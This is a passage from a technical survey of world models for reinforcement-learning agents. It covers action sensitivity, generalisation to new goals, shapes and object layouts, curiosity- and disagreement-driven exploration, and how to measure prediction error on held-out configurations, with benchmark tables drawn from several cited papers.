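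where $T_a$ is the true outcome distribution for action $a$, $T_\rho$ is the average of these distributions, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. For an agent in the open on the grid, four equally likely moves lead to four different cells. The best a state-only model can do is give each cell a probability of one quarter, for an error of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can reach zero.

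**Measuring action sensitivity.** *AnyGoal* tests for this shortcut by holding the state fixed and changing only the action:

$$S_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}} \lVert \phi_\theta(s,a) - \phi_\theta(s,a') \rVert_2$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}$ is a fixed set of alternatives, and $\phi_\theta$ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. For flat movement, the alternatives form a 3×3 grid of directions with "stay" in the middle. For a robot arm that takes five motor commands, the researchers ran recorded commands from one typical state, kept those close to other recorded commands, and chose nine that moved the hand to roughly evenly spaced points.

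The model was less sensitive to actions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. In Push-T, the expert nearly always moves towards the block when far from it, and the model responded less to other actions there. The same happened near the passage between two rooms and, for a robot lifting a cube, at low gripper heights where most actions are vertical.

This is only suggestive, because the score has no correct value to compare with. An agent pressed into a corner, for example, should respond weakly to some actions. On the grid, the experimenter can use the simulator to count the different outcomes that the four moves produce from each placement. There are four in the open and three in an empty corner, and the model should predict the same number.

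### Results on new goals

*AnyGoal* changes the goal in four existing tasks, which changes how the agent behaves but not the physics. It has eight variants with 400 episodes each. Models train only on the original task. Five models predict from images, and three smaller ones receive the true state, such as exact positions and angles, so errors in reading images cannot affect them.

The table gives the true-state models' prediction error on each variant, divided by their error on the original task. Each prediction spans five environment steps. The table also gives the percentage of successful plans, first on the original task and then on the variant, for a true-state transformer and the image-based LeWorldModel.

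| Original task | Variant and its goal | Contact? | Error ratio, three true-state models | Success, true-state transformer | Success, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | TR-Route: follow a bent route | No | 0.01–1.03 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 81 |
| Push-T | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | No | 1.19–1.32 | 93 → 100 | 85 → 27 |
| Push-T | Stack-T: lay the block across the goal marker | Yes | 70–476 | 93 → 71 | 85 → 46 |
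| Push-T | Anti-goal: push the block away from its usual goal | Yes | 13–52 | 93 → 81 | 85 → 57 |
| Insert-Peg | Avoid-Peg: move round the box without touching the peg | No | 0.08–1.45 | 74 → 92 | 27 → 28 |
| Insert-Peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out | Yes | 3.6–54 | 74 → 17 | 27 → 6 |
| Cube | Cube-Hop: move the gripper only | No | 0.06–30 | 30 → 95 | 31 → 7 |
| Cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 0.58–1,026 | 30 → 19 | 31 → 27 |

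The models mostly still predicted free movement well when the goal changed. The exception was Cube-Hop, where two of the three true-state models made errors 14 and 30 times as large as on the original task. The transformer still planned successfully in 95 per cent of Cube-Hop trials, because moving a gripper through open space does not require precise prediction. On contact tasks, the true-state models' errors usually rose by one to three orders of magnitude. These models were given the exact position of every object, so poor vision cannot explain the whole failure.

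Reporting the absolute error next to each ratio avoids confusion, because the ratio depends on the model's starting error. On Cube-Diagonal, the transformer's error rose 940-fold, from 0.000056 to about 0.053. The third model, a generative one, appeared to improve, with its error falling from 0.052 to about 0.030, a ratio of 0.58. Both models predicted badly on the variant, and the generative model had done so from the start. The image-based models' errors also cannot be compared directly, because each model measures error in its own latent or pixel space.

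LeWorldModel learned to push a block but often failed at Avoid-T, an easier variant that only requires moving around the block. Its one-step error rose by a modest 42 per cent, but its planning success fell from 84.7 to 27.3 per cent. The true-state models succeeded in at least 99 per cent of trials, so the positions and actions contain all the information the task requires.

A related model, the Sensorimotor World Model, stayed at about 85 per cent. It shares LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor design but must also recover the action from each pair of successive latent states, which encourages it to represent the effects of actions. On Stack-T, where contact matters, it fell to 32 per cent, below LeWorldModel's 46. The two models also differ in how many past frames they use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

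Familiar positions in a new combination can produce an image unlike any in training, which the encoder may encode incorrectly before any prediction begins. The factor checks cannot detect this problem. It does not arise in TwoRoom, because only the agent's position varies and every position is familiar. Planning success on TR-Route still fell by 9 to 17 points for three of the five image-based models, while the other two stayed at 100 per cent. Unfamiliar images cannot explain those drops, which suggests that distances in the models' latent spaces are a poor guide for the planner.

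### When a new combination needs no extrapolation

*AnyGoal* also states a condition under which a model should handle new combinations. It divides the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within regime $r$, the next value of each factor depends only on a few of the state and action variables, $u_k$:

$$z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r}(u_{k,t})$$

The whole combination may then be new while every small group of inputs is familiar:

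$$\mathcal{C}^{\text{te}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}, \qquad \mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{te}} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_{k,r}^{\text{tr}} \quad \text{for all } k, r$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{k,r}$ is the set of values that $u_k$ takes in that regime. If the model has learned each piece to within $\epsilon_{k,r}$ on the training data, its total error on the new combination is at most $\big(\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2\big)^{1/2}$. The proof takes a good deal for granted. Training must have found the right pieces, and the model must recognise which regime applies. The researchers present this as a sufficient condition and do not claim that expert recordings satisfy it.

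A model could score 99.93 per cent on the right-half hold-out without having learned that blocks obstruct each other. The training placements already cover ordinary pushes of each block in every cell, so a model that treats each block as though the other did not exist fails only when the agent pushes one block against the other, which happens in 176 of the 246,016 held-out transitions.

Training contains at most 208 transitions of this kind, all with at least one block on the left. A model that uses the offset between the blocks can apply what it learns from these transitions to the right half, while one that stores pairs of cells cannot. The experimenter should therefore score the 176 cases separately and check that the training data include a reasonable share of the 208.

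Cube-Diagonal may not meet the condition at all. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle are each familiar, but gripping the cube across opposite edges is a new form of contact. The checks on separate factors still pass because none of them measures the angle between gripper and cube. The largest errors in the benchmark may therefore come from a test that requires some extrapolation.

### Whether separate object representations help

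If small groups of inputs are what matters, a model that represents each object separately, as the one by Kipf and colleagues does, should have an advantage. Researchers often call each object's latent vector a slot, and these object-centric models apply the same prediction network to every slot. FIOC-WM, which *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces, assumes that the changing properties $d^i$ of object $i$, such as position and velocity, follow

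$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j)$$

with noise terms left out. Here $c^i$ holds fixed properties such as colour and mass, and $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is the set of objects that interact with object $i$ at that moment. Another object adds another term to the sum, so the model can run on scenes with more objects than it trained on. The set $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ does much of the work. On the grid, it must link the two blocks only when the agent is pushing one into the other. If it linked them whenever they were adjacent, the second block would have the same effect whether or not the agent was pushing.

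Adding an object, such as the third block on the grid, is extrapolation. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that methods designed for new combinations within a fixed set of objects have rarely been tested on new sets of objects.

FIOC-WM tests changes in the number of objects using a simulated robot arm that pushes cubes and flips switches. The systems were trained on three objects and then tested on six and eight, with FIOC-WM's world model frozen.

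| System | Separate objects? | Learned dynamics? | 3 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | Yes | Yes | 93% | 81% | 70% |
| EIT | Yes | No | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2 | No | Yes | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| DreamerV3 | No | Yes | 96% | 54% | 44% |

All four systems start within four points of each other, so a better start does not explain the differences between them with more objects. The two that represent objects separately lose less performance than the two that don't. EIT has no world model but still beats TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, so much of the benefit may come from the policy's representation of the scene rather than from better prediction.

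FIOC-WM also has a two-level policy that first chooses which objects should interact and then carries out the interaction. On LIBERO, a suite of simulated household tasks, the full system had a 70 per cent success rate on new combinations. The rate fell to 52 per cent without the model of interactions and to 42 per cent without the two-level policy. Comparing whole systems would therefore overstate the gain from the world model alone.

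The test of object number does not include a system trained on eight objects, and eight may be harder than three even for such a system. There is evidence for this in a simpler environment, where FIOC-WM's error in inferring which objects interact rose from 0.09 with three objects to 0.27 with nine, although it was trained each time on the number of objects it was tested on. FIOC-WM also sets the number of slots to the number of objects plus two, so someone has to count the objects first.

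*Dyn-O* (2025), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, provides a cleaner test of prediction. They trained on a million transitions from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games, and scored 20-step rollouts on 500 unseen levels. One version of their model groups image features into 31 to 63 object slots, and another uses the same kind of dynamics model on 196 square image patches. DreamerV3, included for comparison, receives the same frozen image features. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, the object version scored 0.33, the patch version 0.41 and DreamerV3 0.42.

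The patch version is the useful control because it differs from the object version in little except the grouping into objects. The object version had an advantage overall, but in the game Caveflyer it did worse than DreamerV3 on three of four measures, with an LPIPS of 0.61 against 0.53. The object version also had help from a segmentation model that marked out objects during training. The published scores cover only unseen levels, so it is unclear whether the object version predicts better in general or loses less accuracy on new levels.

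### New shapes

Testing a model on an unseen shape requires it to extrapolate to a new type of object, but the shape's edges and corners may be familiar, and a model that has learned how a pusher meets an edge could reuse that knowledge. PushObj tests this by replacing the T-shaped block in Push-T. In *VIScore*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) trained models on the T alone and tested them on six other shapes. With goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 79.1 per cent of trials on the new shapes, compared with 10.1 per cent for random actions. Its success rate on the T was about 91 per cent.

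At longer distances the result reverses. With goals 50 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 61.8 per cent of trials on the new shapes and 44 per cent on the T. At 75 steps, it succeeded in 44.3 and 21 per cent. The unfamiliar shapes are unlikely to be easier to push. Wu and colleagues built the new episodes by replaying the expert's actions for the T with another shape in its place, and they note that some shapes stop moving after the first steps. *AdaJEPA* (2026) reports that contact is much sparser in this kind of replay because the pusher often misses the block. If the block never moves, the model can reach the goal by moving the pusher without pushing the block.

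Random actions are a weak control for goals that need no pushing, because they seldom move the pusher to its goal position. A controller that moves the pusher straight there and ignores the block would show how many such goals there are. *AdaJEPA* instead selects for episodes with contact, and trains on four shapes before testing on all seven.

*Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026) trains its world models on 20,000 recordings of four shapes (I, square, Z and a small T) and tests them on three new ones (L, a larger T and a plus sign). The larger T closely resembles a training shape and the other two do not, so the three should be scored separately. The paper screens the test problems, keeping 50 per shape and balancing their difficulty. On average, the block has to move 45 pixels and turn 37 degrees. The screening also drops problems in which the pusher must first circle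 round the block, so success rates on the rest will overstate how well a system handles arbitrary goals.

These choices make scores from different PushObj tests hard to compare. DINO-WM's 0.34 on unfamiliar shapes and LeWorldModel's 79.1 per cent come from different data as well as different models.

### Moved objects

Moving objects to new places is the closest robotic equivalent of the grid's new placements. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested their system on six LIBERO tasks in which both the target and the distracting objects had moved since training. The system chooses each movement in four steps.

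1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, proposes a target position for the gripper.
2. The world model generates a video of the arm carrying out that proposal.
3. The vision-language model looks for problems in the video, such as a collision with the rim of a basket, and corrects the target.
4. The system tries several neighbouring targets, imagines the grasp that would follow each, and carries out the most promising one.

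The system succeeded in 82.0 per cent of 300 trials. Two large policies that imitate demonstrations managed 1.7 and 0 per cent, often reaching for the place where the object used to be. The same planner with the same grasping policy and extra reasoning, but without imagined rollouts, scored 37.7 per cent and is the more informative control. With one imagined rollout per decision and no search among neighbours, the system reached 66 per cent, so a large part of the gain came from predicting the consequences of a single plan.

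The world model's own accuracy in new layouts is less clear. It receives the arm's future movement as drawn skeleton images, whereas rival models receive it as a list of numbers. On familiar LIBERO tasks, its third-person video scored 23.13 decibels for picture quality, against 20.10 for a strong rival that trained for twice as long. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the arrangement of objects varies, the scores were 22.79 and 19.76. Both models lost 0.34 decibels, so by this measure the skeleton images improve prediction in both settings but don't make the model more robust to new arrangements. On LPIPS, a measure of perceptual error, the model with skeleton images worsened less, from 0.085 to 0.097, against 0.109 to 0.137 for the rival.

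Success in moved layouts may also require little new knowledge of contact. The grasping policy, trained on only five demonstrations per task, failed on its own but could grasp an object once the planner had brought the gripper close. At that point, the gripper's position relative to the object is familiar, even though both are in a new part of the table. Scoring the predicted video separately for the approach and for contact would show whether the model also predicts contact correctly in the new layouts.

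## How the agent's exploration decides what the model can predict

A world model trains only on the transitions its agent records while exploring, so the agent's choice of moves determines what the model can learn. Random moves mostly produce the same few events. If every placement on the grid were equally likely, 100,000 random moves would include about 84,700 steps into an empty cell and 12,500 bumps against the edge. About 2,300 would shift a block, and only about 38 would push one block against the other, leaving the model with very little evidence about how blocks obstruct each other.

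Better exploration methods use an intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes from its own models or experience and that doesn't depend on any task. The agent then plans, or trains a policy, to maximize this score.

### Prediction error and disagreement

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent wherever its model predicts badly. This sends the agent towards events the model has yet to learn, but Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that the agent can compute the error only after it arrives. It then returns to places that surprised it earlier, which may no longer be new.

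An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a television showing static, because the static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. The static may already be part of the scene, or the agent may turn it on by pressing a button. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gathers data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove.

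*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds this trap into a 30×30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The best possible prediction for a random pattern is one half for every pixel, which leaves a permanent error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The paper's method rewards improvement in prediction error, so the reward fades on the random cells, where the error can't fall below this level. Every 100 steps, the experimenter tests the model on all 450 learnable cells, wherever the agent is. This makes the test suitable for comparing exploration methods, because an average over visited cells would favour an agent that had stayed in one corner.

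Ensemble disagreement is a way to estimate what the model does not know before the agent goes there. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several models on the agent's experience and rewards the agent for the spread of their predictions. Where the agent has explored well, all the models have enough data and agree. Elsewhere their different starting weights lead them to different answers. Plan2Explore, the method of Sekar and colleagues, applies this to latent world models. With $K$ models, where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

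$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Suppose five models predict which column the red block will be in after an untried push, and their predictions are 5, 5, 6, 6 and 5. The average is 5.4, and the disagreement, measured as sample variance, is 0.3. If the agent makes the push and the block lands in column 6, all five models should predict 6 after training on the result, and the disagreement should fall to zero.

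Disagreement also fades on noise, though more slowly. Suppose a lamp on the grid is lit at random on half of all steps. Models trained on squared error converge on the average outcome, so each ends up predicting 0.5. Their squared error stays at 0.25, while their disagreement shrinks towards zero. But after only ten observations, models trained on different resamples of those ten would still have a disagreement of about 0.25/10 = 0.025, so the agent would keep exploring the lamp for a while.

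Sekar and colleagues justify the formula through information gain, the amount that the next observation $h$ would reveal about the model's parameters $w$:

$$I(h; w \mid s,a) = H(h \mid s,a) - H(h \mid w,s,a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation, and the second is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the right parameters. Their models assume the same noise everywhere, so the second term is constant and the agent can increase the information gain only by seeking disagreement.

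Plan2Explore repeats a short loop:

1. Record a few random episodes.
2. Train the world model, and five small one-step models beside it, on all the data so far.
3. Inside the world model, train an exploration policy to reach states where the five models will disagree.
4. Run that policy in the real environment, add the new episodes to the data, and return to step 2.

In step 3 the agent can look for novelty several moves ahead, in states it has never reached. A version that looked only one move beyond the recorded data scored lower.

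Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with image input. After exploration, they revealed a reward function and trained a policy entirely inside the learned model. Overall, Plan2Explore beat random action and prediction-error curiosity, and it came close to Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout. The researchers also trained Dreamer on a simulated cheetah with a reward for running forward, then used its model for running backward and for flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as badly as random exploration on these three tasks, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The data Dreamer collected while pursuing one task was too narrow for the others, much like expert recordings. These scores are task rewards, so they measure the model's accuracy only indirectly.

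### Exploration in scenes with several objects

In a scene with loose objects, most possible states and actions involve no contact. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) addresses this with CEE-US, which also seeks disagreement among five models. Its models are graph neural networks, which treat each object as a node and compute how the objects in each pair affect each other. At every step, a planner searches for the action sequence with the highest total disagreement.

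In one of their environments, which resembles the block-pushing grid, a ball slides around a floor and pushes four kinds of object. After 25 rounds of 2,000 transitions, the graph networks disagreed mainly around the objects, and the ball went there. Ordinary networks, which take the whole scene as one list of numbers, needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates and also disagreed strongly about the walls.

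To compare the recorded data alone, the researchers gave 500,000 transitions from each exploration method to the same offline learner, which trains a policy from fixed recordings.

| Exploration method | Reward | Success, moving to a place | Success, moving one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEE-US (graph networks, planner) | Disagreement | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary networks, planner | Disagreement | 1.00 | 0.20 |
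| Ordinary networks, trained policy | Disagreement | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Random network distillation | Novelty of the state | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | Error | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The first three methods all seek disagreement, but their success in moving an object ranges from 0.06 to 0.90. Describing exploration only as "disagreement-based" therefore leaves out much of what determines the data.

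The learned models were also used directly to plan a new task, pushing all the objects to one spot. After 100 rounds, CEE-US delivered 70 per cent of the objects and the planner with ordinary networks delivered 8 per cent. After 250 rounds, they delivered 91 and 90 per cent, so with four objects the advantage of CEE-US was that it learned faster. CEE-US had trained on four objects but also delivered 93 per cent with three and with five.

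Two later systems from the same research group add human preferences to disagreement. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023), the agent also earns reward for orderly arrangements. It built towers during free play, and its model did substantially better on assembly tasks afterwards. SENSEI, which Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) describe, asks GPT-4 which of two images from the environment is more interesting and trains a reward model on the answers. The agent's reward is

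$$r = r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted interest and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is the disagreement. The weight $\beta$ is small in dull states and larger once the predicted interest passes a threshold, so the agent first goes to something interesting and then tries new actions there. In a dungeon game and on a simulated desk, it interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did.

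The images that GPT-4 compares come from an earlier run of Plan2Explore, which took 500,000 steps in the game and a million on the desk. Those steps have to be counted when comparing agents at equal experience. An agent's preferences also make some situations rarer in its data. An agent on the grid that favoured neat rows of blocks would record fewer scattered placements, and testing on held-out neat rows would not reveal this gap in the data.

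### Choosing which configurations to explore

The methods described so far choose actions within an episode and leave the starting configuration to the simulator. WAKER, an algorithm by Rigter and colleagues, also chooses the configuration. It keeps an error estimate $e_\theta$ for every configuration $\theta$ it has visited, and works as follows.

1. With probability 0.2, draw a configuration uniformly at random from the training range. Otherwise draw one already visited, with probability proportional to $\exp(e_\theta/\eta)$. The estimates are rescaled first, and a lower temperature $\eta$ concentrates the choice on the highest ones.
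2. Run the exploration policy there for one episode, add the episode to the data and train the world model.
3. Take recorded episodes, continue them in imagination from their recorded states, and measure the ensemble disagreement along the way. Use the result to update $e_\theta$ for the configuration of each episode.
4. Train the exploration policy on the same imagined rollouts and return to step 1.

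Suppose three configurations have rescaled estimates of 1, 0 and −1, and $\eta = 1$. The weighted draw picks them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Mixing in the uniform draws changes these to 60, 26 and 14 per cent, so the agent still visits the configuration that seems easiest about one time in seven.

WAKER-M chooses configurations by the size of the estimated error. WAKER-R chooses them by how fast that estimate is falling, so it moves on from configurations where more data no longer help. Rigter and colleagues focus on the configurations where the model's error is largest because a bound links that maximum error to the loss from acting on the model's predictions.

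The researchers tested WAKER in four simulated domains. In Clean Up, a simple robot pushes coloured blocks to goal areas, and the size of the arena, the number of blocks and their colours vary. Car Clean Up replaces the robot with a small car. In the other two domains, a walking robot and a hopping robot cross terrain that varies in height and steepness. The researchers trained the world models for six days without rewards, with five seeds per method. They then revealed the tasks, trained a policy for each one inside the model and ran each policy in 100 randomly drawn configurations. The main score is the average over the worst 10 of these.

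The table gives results for Clean Up. The first score is for sorting blocks by colour in the worst 10 configurations. The second is the average over three tasks and all test arenas, with one more block than in any training arena.

| Choice of configurations | Choice of actions | Sorting, worst 10 of 100 | One extra block, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER-M | Plan2Explore | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| WAKER-R | Plan2Explore | 0.643 | 0.479 |
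| Weighted by hand towards complex arenas | Plan2Explore | 0.482 | 0.515 |
| Uniform | Plan2Explore | 0.397 | 0.329 |
| Hardest arena only | Plan2Explore | 0.240 | 0.475 |
| WAKER-M | Random | 0.007 | 0.169 |
| Uniform | Random | 0.000 | 0.093 |

WAKER-M's lead over uniform sampling on the sorting task is more than four times its standard error across seeds. Choosing good configurations barely helped an agent that moved at random, probably because it seldom pushed blocks in any arena. Random action was more effective in Car Clean Up, where WAKER-M scored 0.433 on sorting and uniform sampling scored 0.337.

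Training only in the hardest arena gave the worst sorting score among the Plan2Explore agents, since the policies also had to work in arenas unlike that one. When the test added an extra block, which made the test arenas more like the training arena, the same method beat uniform sampling by 0.146. Hand-weighting towards complex arenas came within 0.015 of WAKER-M on this test, a gap smaller than its standard error, so much of WAKER-M's gain may come from practising in crowded arenas. Unlike hand-weighting, WAKER-M doesn't require anyone to know in advance which arenas those are.

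The gains on terrain were smaller. In the worst 10 configurations, the walking robot scored 818 with WAKER-M and 749 with uniform sampling. On the hopping robot's standing task, uniform sampling scored 662 and WAKER-M 640, a difference within the variation between seeds.

Rigter and colleagues also compared predicted images with real ones along paths taken by a competent policy. In the worst 10 per cent of cases, the error was lower with WAKER than with uniform sampling. The 100 test configurations came from the range the agents had explored, so this comparison and the sorting score both test interpolation.

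### How far coverage explains a model's errors

Coverage is the share of possible states and actions that appear in the training data. Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that gaps in coverage are the main cause of rollouts that look realistic but differ from what would really happen. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks and kept another ten tasks for testing.

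They describe three kinds of failure. The encoder may misrepresent an unfamiliar scene, for example by replacing a new maze's walls with those of a familiar one. The model may ignore the action, a shortcut that training on expert recordings also encourages. A rollout may drift into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a goal.

Three warning signals can be computed from the model without an ensemble. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the new latent state is from the original. The second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model generates it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies with the random seed. Each signal is divided by the amount of motion in the scene, and each had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of held-out rollouts.

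Other results complicate the case for coverage. Hansen and Wang scored each signal by how reliably it ranked failing cases above sound ones, where 0.5 is chance. At detecting rollouts that did no better than repeating the last frame, the three signals scored 0.919 to 0.939, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.927. The number of recorded frames per task scored only 0.534, so the quantity of data is a poor guide to coverage. Many hours of video from an Atari game can still leave out parts of the game.

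They then collected 50 episodes for each of the ten new tasks in several ways and trained the model further on each set. The curious agent looked for states with a high re-encoding signal. The table gives the quality of predicted rollouts, in decibels above a baseline that repeats the last frame, and a planning score from 0 to 1.

| Extra training data | Rollouts, expert test episodes | Rollouts, human-play test episodes | Planning score |
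|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.22 | −10.82 | 0.276 |
| Random action | +1.74 | +3.59 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +2.66 | +3.35 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.64 | +3.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.20 | +5.58 | 0.362 |

All four data sets made the model's predictions much better, but random data lowered its planning score. Hansen and Wang note that curiosity data reached about 90 per cent of the planning score of expert data. The model scored 0.276 with no extra data, and the gain from curiosity data over that score was 57 per cent of the gain from expert data. Each task had three planning episodes, so differences of a few hundredths are uncertain.

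The rollout scores depend on who recorded the test episodes. On expert episodes, the models trained on curiosity and expert data scored the same, and the model trained on random actions scored worst. On human play, the random-action model beat both. Comparing exploration methods therefore requires a test set that none of them collected, such as the grid test, whose cases come from the simulator.

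### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement is only part of a model's error. For $K$ predictions $\mu_k$ with average $\bar\mu$, and a true outcome $y$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 + (\bar\mu - y)^2.$$

The left side is the models' average squared error. The first term on the right is their disagreement, here divided by $K$ instead of $K-1$. The last term is their shared error, which nobody can compute without knowing the true outcome. In the earlier example, with predictions of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 5 and a true column of 6, the average squared error of 0.6 splits into 0.24 of disagreement and 0.36 of shared error.

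The models in an ensemble can share their entire error. Suppose the agent has never pushed one block against the other, and all five models have learned that a pushed block moves one cell. When the other block is in the way, they all predict that the pushed block moves. Their disagreement is zero even though each prediction is off by one cell, so an agent that seeks disagreement has no reason to try the push.

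Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested how well disagreement between predictors tracks their error in Push-T. They trained three predictors on DINO-WM's image encoder and used a separate readout to convert latent states into block positions, which let them measure error in pixels. Under familiar conditions, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 after 15 imagined steps.

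They then made the floor slippery partway through an episode, so the block kept sliding after a push. The one-step error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, more than any other change did. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal episodes went off in 2 per cent of the slippery ones.

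All the training episodes had the same friction, and on that floor a block moves only while the pusher touches it. The latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image, so the predictors did not need to learn how the block was already moving. Khan and Šiljak confirmed this by replacing the earlier images in the model's input with copies of the latest one. The error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. They conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its members would use the motion that reveals the new floor. Training on several frictions probably would help, but only with friction. Their predictors were trained for about 5 per cent as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, but that model also ignored the block's motion.

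In Dreamer-type models, disagreement can fall during an imagined rollout even as the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states in four control tasks. Disagreement began high and soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the simulator's. The rollouts had drifted back towards states that the model knew well. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Khan and Šiljak saw no such drift, and disagreement in their models kept growing with the length of the rollout, so the pattern depends on the architecture. Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar states by high disagreement, which leaves out any state where the models agreed from the start but were wrong.

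An experimenter can therefore use disagreement between models to steer exploration, but still needs a held-out test. If disagreement is a poor estimate of the error, exploration wastes some steps before real outcomes correct the models, whereas using it in place of a test leaves the error undetected. An agent that seeks disagreement also keeps collecting data until the disagreement is gone, so a low value at the end doesn't show that the model is right.

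Curious exploration can also interfere with the held-out test. The models never train on transitions that touch a reserved placement, so their disagreement about those placements tends to persist. This keeps attracting the agent, which uses its budget on transitions that the experimenter discards. With the right-half hold-out, a curious agent may learn to push the second block across the middle line on purpose. Setting the intrinsic reward to zero in reserved placements removes this incentive, and ending the episode when the agent enters one limits the loss to a single transition. An algorithm such as WAKER must also exclude the reserved placements from its uniform draws.

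## Measuring prediction error on held-out configurations

When exploration ends, the experimenter has a frozen model and a set of placements the model has never trained on. To score the model's predictions, the experimenter must choose which policy produces the test trajectories, in what space to measure the error, how many steps to predict, how to summarise over configurations, and which baselines to compare against. Any of these choices can change which of two models looks better.

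### Which policy produces the test trajectories

A one-step test on the grid needs no policy, because the simulator can try all four moves from every reserved placement. A ten-step test has about a million possible action sequences per placement, so it needs a policy to choose which ones to run. Random moves alone are a poor choice, because a ten-step random rollout contains only about 0.23 pushes on average.

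Collecting test data with the exploration policy is also risky, because that policy leads to the states the model has seen most. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, instead collected 1,000 separate test episodes with random actions, correlating each action with the previous one so that the agent covered more ground. A planner reaches different states from either of these policies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, warn that planners steer toward states where the model is too optimistic, so good average accuracy does not prevent serious errors in the states a planner chooses.

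In Atari Pong, a change of policy revealed world-model errors that the original policies had avoided. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five published agents whose policies learn inside a world model. They froze the world models and ran each with the same outside policy, which had learned in the real game. At each step, this policy chose an action from the image the model had generated, and the model generated the next image. In some rollouts, the ball or a paddle disappeared, the ball reversed direction in mid-flight, or the paddle did not respond to the action. Rollouts under the agents' own policies had looked consistent because each policy had learned together with its model.

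Lu and colleagues then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and played it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| System | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each score is an average over 20 games with a single training seed, but the gap is wide and extends beyond Pong. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, the new policies scored lower than the original agents on 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

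One explanation for the gap is that the original agents keep playing the real game while they learn, so new data correct the model wherever the policy currently goes. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the world models partway through training and let the policies continue training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, and Simulus did not get worse, so this explains only part of the gap. The study held out no configurations and only the policy was new, so an agent's own score is weak evidence about its world model even in familiar situations.

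On the grid, the experimenter can use two test policies, one that moves at random and a scripted one that walks up to a block and pushes it. Neither should be a policy that was used to collect the training data.

### True state, pixels or latent states

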